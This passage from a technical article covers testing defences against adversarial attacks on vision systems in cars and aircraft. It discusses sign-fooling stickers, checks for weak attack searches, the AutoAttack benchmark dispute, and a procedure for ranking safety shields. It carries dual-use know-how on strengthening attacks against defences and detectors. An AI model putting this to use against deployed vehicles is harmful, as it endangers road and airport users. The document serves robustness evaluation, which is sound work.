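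Memory doesn't fully explain why most of the stickers failed, since the car without it resisted every attack and the only car the stickers fooled had it. The cars' own networks may differ too much from the public ones for most of the stickers to transfer.

The test speed may also have affected the results. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, which gave the cars roughly 22 seconds to detect the sign. At 35 miles per hour they would have had about 3 seconds. By the same formula, an attack that hides the sign in 95 per cent of one-second stretches would succeed on about 32 per cent of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 85 per cent at 35.

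A car has to remember the current speed limit after the sign has gone out of view, and a stop sign applies until the car reaches it. Nothing suggests that the manufacturers added memory as a defence, but it does hinder attacks that hide signs. It also makes false signs more dangerous, because the car needs to detect one only briefly.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) present DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to make pictures that look to people like logos or graffiti but that a car recognises as a traffic sign. It too was a transferred attack, yet it succeeded 97 per cent of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial cars from leading brands. In a simulation of a complete driving system, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while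 the earlier attacks used for comparison caused none, so a tester using only those earlier attacks would have found no failures.

The low success rate in Wang and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence of how production cars respond to attacks in general. The test covered three older attacks that hide signs, and attacks had changed in both goal and quality by the time of DiffSign.

### Few attackers, few runs and undisclosed cars

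Wang and colleagues repeated each combination three times. With three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an attack's true success rate extends up to 71 per cent if every run fails, and down to 29 per cent if every run succeeds. Their overall finding is firmer than the result for any one car, because none of the 84 runs across 28 combinations succeeded. Ma and colleagues used ten runs per scenario. Bao and colleagues reproduced only one scenario per filter on the real humanoid, which cost about $50,000 and could have been damaged in a collision.

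None of these studies tested a real robot or vehicle with a perception attack optimised against its shield. Bao and colleagues' attacker knew the filter but did not tamper with the sensors. The attackers who altered images or signs optimised their changes only against a network. Most tests of learned attackers, which account for later steps when choosing each false reading, have so far used simulated controllers without a shield.

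Wang and colleagues also agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars. They list five models and tested four, but don't say which car was which model. Owners can't find out whether their car is the one that missed the stop signs, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same car after a software update.

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how widely the results apply. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would be about 19 per cent, and even that assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

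## How to tell whether the attack was strong enough

Most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on road signs failed to fool production cars. The cars may have been robust, or the stickers may have been weak. Every failed attack leaves this doubt, and only a proof can remove it, but several easy checks can catch a weak attack.

### Results that a thorough search cannot give

Most of the checks rest on one inequality. Suppose a set of attacks A₂ contains every attack in a smaller set A₁. Then

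max F(S, a) over A₁ ≤ max F(S, a) over A₂.

An attacker with more options can still use the old ones, so extra options can't reduce the most harm it can do. If the better-equipped attacker does less harm in a test, and chance can't explain the gap, the search failed to find that attacker's strongest attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this reasoning to attacks on image classifiers. Its simplest check compares the optimised attack with random search. The tester tries at least 10,000 random changes on each picture, all within the limit ε, and the optimised attack should succeed more often than this search. If a random change fools the network on a picture where the optimiser failed, the optimiser needs improving. At some settings in the comparison of five shields, the optimised kernel did no better than random ones.

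A larger ε should never reduce the attacker's success. Doubling the number of search steps should barely increase it. If success rises a lot, the first search stopped too early. Attacks with full access to a network usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million.

With no limit on ε, the attacker should always succeed, because they could turn every picture into the same plain grey square and the classifier could then do no better than chance. If an attack fails even then, the attack is flawed.

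Shields complicate this last check. An attacker who can dictate every reading should be able to drive most shielded aircraft off the taxiway, but a shield that permits only actions safe from every position would block every action and leave the aircraft stuck. The tester should therefore expect nearly every run to fail or get stuck. If many runs still finish safely, either the attack is weak or the aircraft can taxi safely with little help from its camera.

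An attack should also work better when the attacker knows more about the shield. An attack with full access should outperform one without it, and an attack built for a particular shield should outperform any attack transferred from another shield.

If a defence makes random choices, the tester can fix those choices, confirm that the attack works, and then switch the randomness back on. The attack then needs more effort to overcome the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that, in tests of one randomised defence, raising a setting of the adaptive attack from 5 to 100 brought the attacker's estimate of the loss, which guides the search, much closer to its true value. A tester who stopped at 5 could have concluded that the defence was robust when the attack had failed only because its estimates were too noisy.

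### Faults inside the search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the search as well as its result. They describe six warning signs that a program can detect automatically:

- The gradient is zero, or the program can't calculate it.
- The loss jumps about when the picture barely changes.
- The search found a successful attack along the way but returned a later, unsuccessful one.
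- The loss was still improving when the search stopped.
- The attack fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself.
- The attack fails even without a limit on the change.

The third fault was found in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The fifth is the one to watch for when testing shields, because it appears when an attack fools the perception network alone but fails when transferred to the whole system.

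Pintor and colleagues found none of the signs in two sound evaluations, but they warn that the absence of signs doesn't rule out a stronger attack. A sign also doesn't show how large the error is. The sixth sign appeared for all six networks they took from recent work on robust classifiers, but they don't report a stronger attack that lowers those scores.

### Planting a weakness

A more direct check is to run the attack on a network known to be vulnerable. To build one, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep every layer of a defended network except the last. They make two groups of altered copies of a picture, one with changes well inside the limit ε and one with changes right at the limit, and train a new last layer to tell the groups apart. If the new layer does so perfectly, every picture in the second group is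 a successful attack within the limit. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified network. If it fails, the problem must be in the attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to thirteen published defences whose original tests were too weak. To pass, an attack had to find the planted weakness in at least 95 per cent of pictures. Eleven of the thirteen original attacks failed. One found the weakness in only 4 per cent of pictures, because the test code let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted weakness, and the real defence's accuracy fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

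Detectors need two versions of the check. The first counts a planted attack only if it escapes detection. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely react to the modified network. The second version therefore counts only attacks that the detector flags. One published attack, which ignored the detector, scored 26 per cent on the first version and 63 per cent on the second. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also targeted the detector. This attack scored 99 per cent and cut the defence's accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

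The check can err in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search found it more than 75 per cent of the time. In the other, the attack worked but the testers had aimed it at the wrong label. Four improved attacks failed the check even though they had already broken the defences they targeted, so failing the check means only that a better attack may exist.

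A tester could also plant a weakness in an action shield, for instance by making it permit any manoeuvre after a secret sequence of readings. With 16 possible readings and 20 steps per run, random readings would hit a given three-reading sequence at least once in 500 runs about 89 per cent of the time, which makes the test too easy. For a four-reading sequence, the chance falls to about 12 per cent. But even a good optimiser might miss a secret sequence, because partial matches give no sign that the search is getting closer. A fairer test would use a weakness that makes the shield gradually more permissive as the readings approach the secret sequence.

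### The dispute over standard suites

All these checks take skill and time, and designers have a motive to stop early. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the pictures where the earlier attacks failed. Two are versions of AutoPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the network. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

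Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 networks. In all but two cases, it reduced accuracy below what the designers had reported, and for 13 networks the gap was more than 10 points. They recommend the suite as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack also makes results from different papers comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it for a public leaderboard with more than 120 entries, which also shows the lowest accuracy to which any other attack has reduced each network. For the top three networks on small colour pictures, this figure and the AutoAttack figure differed by 0.06 points or less. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the lower figures came from the networks' own designers, who ran AutoAttack with one extra attack. They don't show what a purpose-built attack would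 do.

In a harder test, Pintor and colleagues compared the two versions of AutoPGD with attacks they had repaired for each defence. The table shows the percentage of 100 pictures that each defence still classified correctly.

| Defence | Designers' attack | AutoPGD, first version | AutoPGD, second version | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
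| Random image changes | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Varied ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Rejection category | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The better AutoPGD result is within 2 points of the repaired attack's result for four of the seven defences, but the gaps for the other three are 12, 19 and 50 points. A ranking based on AutoPGD would put JPEG compression well ahead of the rest, although the repaired attack left it with 1 per cent. AutoPGD is only half of AutoAttack. The other half includes Square Attack, which might have closed some of these gaps.

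RobustBench's leaderboard doesn't accept defences whose gradients are mostly zero, defences that make random choices, or defences that solve an optimisation problem for each picture. K-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, met these rules. Its designers had reported 52.4 per cent accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack measured 18.5. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, a sign of hidden gradients. Croce and colleagues therefore ran it again from 30 starting points and measured 7.4 per cent. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks in this way.

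The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. The suite is usually accurate when its assumptions hold, and its builders say that other defences need purpose-built attacks. Action shields fall well outside those assumptions. A shield that either permits or blocks an action gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Scarbro and Mangal's shields also replace a blocked action with a random one, and Envelope solves linear programs at every step, so it breaks all three rules. A tester can still run AutoAttack on the perception network alone, but for the shielded system that is a transferred attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how to assemble suites automatically, but its building blocks come from AutoAttack, so it doesn't solve this problem.

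Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack changes pictures so heavily that a simple detector catches nearly all of them. AutoAttack and two older methods, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, each fooled an unprotected network on every picture. With one detector added, AutoAttack's success rate fell to zero, DeepFool's to 53 per cent and Carlini–Wagner's to 43 per cent. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is unrealistically strong. Their results better support the conclusion that the strongest attack on an unprotected network may be the weakest once a detector is added. None of the three attacks took the detector into account, so an adaptive attack might have succeeded more often than any of them.

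The same attack suite can rank networks differently when the perturbation limit ε or the test images change. *GREAT Score* (2023), which proposes a rival measure, reports that AutoAttack's ranking changed slightly between two values of ε, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When AutoAttack ran on computer-generated images, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.6 with RobustBench's.

An attack's strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks with equal query budgets, scoring each attack by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved. AutoPGD scored 90.9 per cent in one library and 26 per cent in another. Such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts. Two laboratories could therefore both test the same network with AutoPGD and reach opposite conclusions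 about it.

### A procedure for ranking shields

No suite exists for shields, so the tester has to build attacks and compare them fairly. The following procedure deals with the biases described so far:

1. Fix what the attacker can change, what they know, their budget and their goal, and use the same terms for every shield.
2. Choose each shield's threshold on separate runs, by a rule written down in advance. Then freeze the shield.
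3. Search for the worst attack on each frozen shield, using the same number of simulated runs and about ten random starting points.
4. Run each search's best attack against every shield, on fresh runs, and enter the fail and stuck rates in a cross-attack table.
5. Report the highest fail rate in each shield's row with the stuck rate beside it.
6. Add a held-out attacker of a different kind, and optimise it afresh against each shield.

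The restarts in step 3 protect against an unlucky search. If one search has a 20 per cent chance of finding the worst attack, ten searches have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding it. If the ten results differ widely, that suggests each search needs more runs.

The budget should be set in runs rather than seconds, because a time limit would give slow shields such as Envelope an unfair advantage. *AttackBench* (2024), the framework behind the results of Cinà and colleagues, similarly counts an attack's queries.

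Step 3 needs particular care when a shield responds to past readings. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish an "adapted" attack, which a person configures once to get past a known defence, from a "self-adaptive" attack, which changes its own settings as the defence responds. They argue that an attacker needs to tune the settings that do damage together with those that avoid detection, because changing one affects the other. For a shield with memory, this means searching over whole sequences of false readings rather than one frame at a time.

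### A worked table

In this example, a tester optimised attacks k, l and m against three invented shields, K, L and M. Each table cell gives the fail rate and then the stuck rate, in per cent, from 600 runs.

| Shield | Attack k | Attack l | Attack m |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 24/10 | 12/9 | 31/8 |
| L | 18/14 | 33/12 | 22/13 |
| M | 9/57 | 14/58 | 20/60 |

Someone who ran only attack l would choose K, which has the lowest fail rate under that attack but the highest under the other two. The highest fail rates across all three attacks are 31 for K, 33 for L and 20 for M, which makes K look slightly better than L.

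But the first row fails one of the checks. Attack m, built for M, makes K fail more often than the attack built for K. With 600 runs per cell, chance would produce a 7-point gap less than 1 per cent of the time, so the search against K was too weak. The tester reruns the search with a larger budget, starting from attack m, and finds an attack that makes K fail in 38 per cent of runs. L and M get the same extra budget to keep the comparison fair, but their maxima don't change, so K now ranks behind L.

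The held-out attacker is a network that learns to choose a false reading for every frame, trained separately against each shield.

| Shield | Worst attack in the table | Held-out attacker |
|---|---|---|
| K | 38/7 | 44/6 |
| L | 33/12 | 36/11 |
| M | 20/60 | 23/59 |

L has fewer failures than K and more safe runs (53 per cent against 50 under the held-out attacker). M has the lowest fail rate but finishes only 18 per cent of runs safely. If an operator used L and cancelled trips at random until 59 per cent went unfinished, about 17 per cent would fail and 24 per cent would finish safely. M does worse on both measures, so its caution is of little use against this attacker.

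The searches targeted only failures. An operator who is also worried about attackers blocking the runway would need a second table of results, for attacks optimised to make each shield get stuck.

### How many runs

If a search tries 20 attacks that each have a true fail rate of 30 per cent, and scores each on 50 runs, the highest score will average about 42 per cent by luck alone. Scoring the winning attack on fresh runs brings the estimate back to about 30. The row maxima have the same problem, though less severely. With three attacks that each have a true fail rate of 30 per cent, scored on 600 runs each, the highest score will average between 31 and 32. A careful tester avoids this bias by picking the worst column from one set of runs and reporting its rate from another.

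Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a picture as a failure if any attack fools it, since a real attacker would choose the best attack for each picture. That is right for a network that always gives the same answer to the same picture, but it can greatly overstate the failure rate in simulated runs, where outcomes vary by chance. If three attacks each cause failure in 30 per cent of runs, independently of one another, and each trial runs all three once, at least one will succeed in 66 per cent of trials. No attacker could achieve this rate, because they can't know in advance which attack will succeed by chance. An attacker who can see the aircraft's starting position could choose an attack to suit it, but the tester should use one set of runs to choose the attack and another to score it.

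In the comparison of five shields, Envelope and Fwd-Sampling failed in 27 and 34.5 per cent of runs under the optimised kernel. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.345 × 0.655) / 0.075²,

or about 590 independent runs per shield. With the 200 that Scarbro and Mangal used, the chance is about 37 per cent.

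Shared random seeds can reduce the number of runs needed per shield below 590. A seed determines a run's random events, such as the starting position and the gusts of wind, so the tester can put both shields through the same situations. Only the pairs in which one shield fails and the other survives help show which is better. With these fail rates, independent runs would give different results in about 43 per cent of pairs. If shared seeds cut this to 22 per cent, about 300 pairs are enough, provided that the tester uses a statistical test for paired results.

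The saving from pairing depends on how similarly the two shields behave. Once they choose different actions, the aircraft are in different places, and the same gust may change the outcome for only one of them. A pilot test of about 50 pairs gives a rough idea of how often the shields disagree.

### What official guidance requires

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of its voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The taxonomy classifies attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as step 1 of the procedure does. It treats strong adaptive attacks as the accepted way to test a defence, but does not specify a search budget or the number of restarts or runs.

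Cinà and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as introducing strict requirements for robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act covers inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't specify how hard a tester must try to find them. Cars and aircraft come mainly under separate EU product laws. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certification based on a weak attack may be worthless. Under rules this general, a manufacturer could pass a system by testing it with the library in which AutoPGD scored 26 per cent.

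### When a full test isn't worth it

Building an adaptive attack can take weeks of skilled work. Much of that time may go into getting the defence to run. Carlini and colleagues report that one team spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them. The computation often takes less time. For Envelope on TaxiNet, ten searches of 100 candidates with 100 runs each would take about two days on one machine.

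The tests that take the least effort should come first, because a shield that already fails too often under random noise or a transferred attack needs no further testing. A full test also adds little if a certificate covers the attacker's whole budget and its limit on failure is acceptable. In that case, checking the certificate's assumptions is more useful.

The hardest case to judge is a system that nobody has a reason to attack. Testing with random errors may be enough if the operator can tolerate occasional failures, but it is unlikely to find very rare ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion. An optimised search may find such a fault quickly, so there is reason to use one even without an attacker.

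Nobody can fill a cross-attack table using a real aircraft, because nine cells of 600 runs each would take 5,400 trips, and the aircraft would run onto the grass in many of them. The ranking has to come from simulation, but a few real runs at low speed can test the simulator. If shield L failed in 36 per cent of real trips under its worst attack, the chance of ten trips without a failure would be only about 1 per cent. Ten safe trips would therefore be good evidence that the attack works less well on the real aircraft than in simulation.
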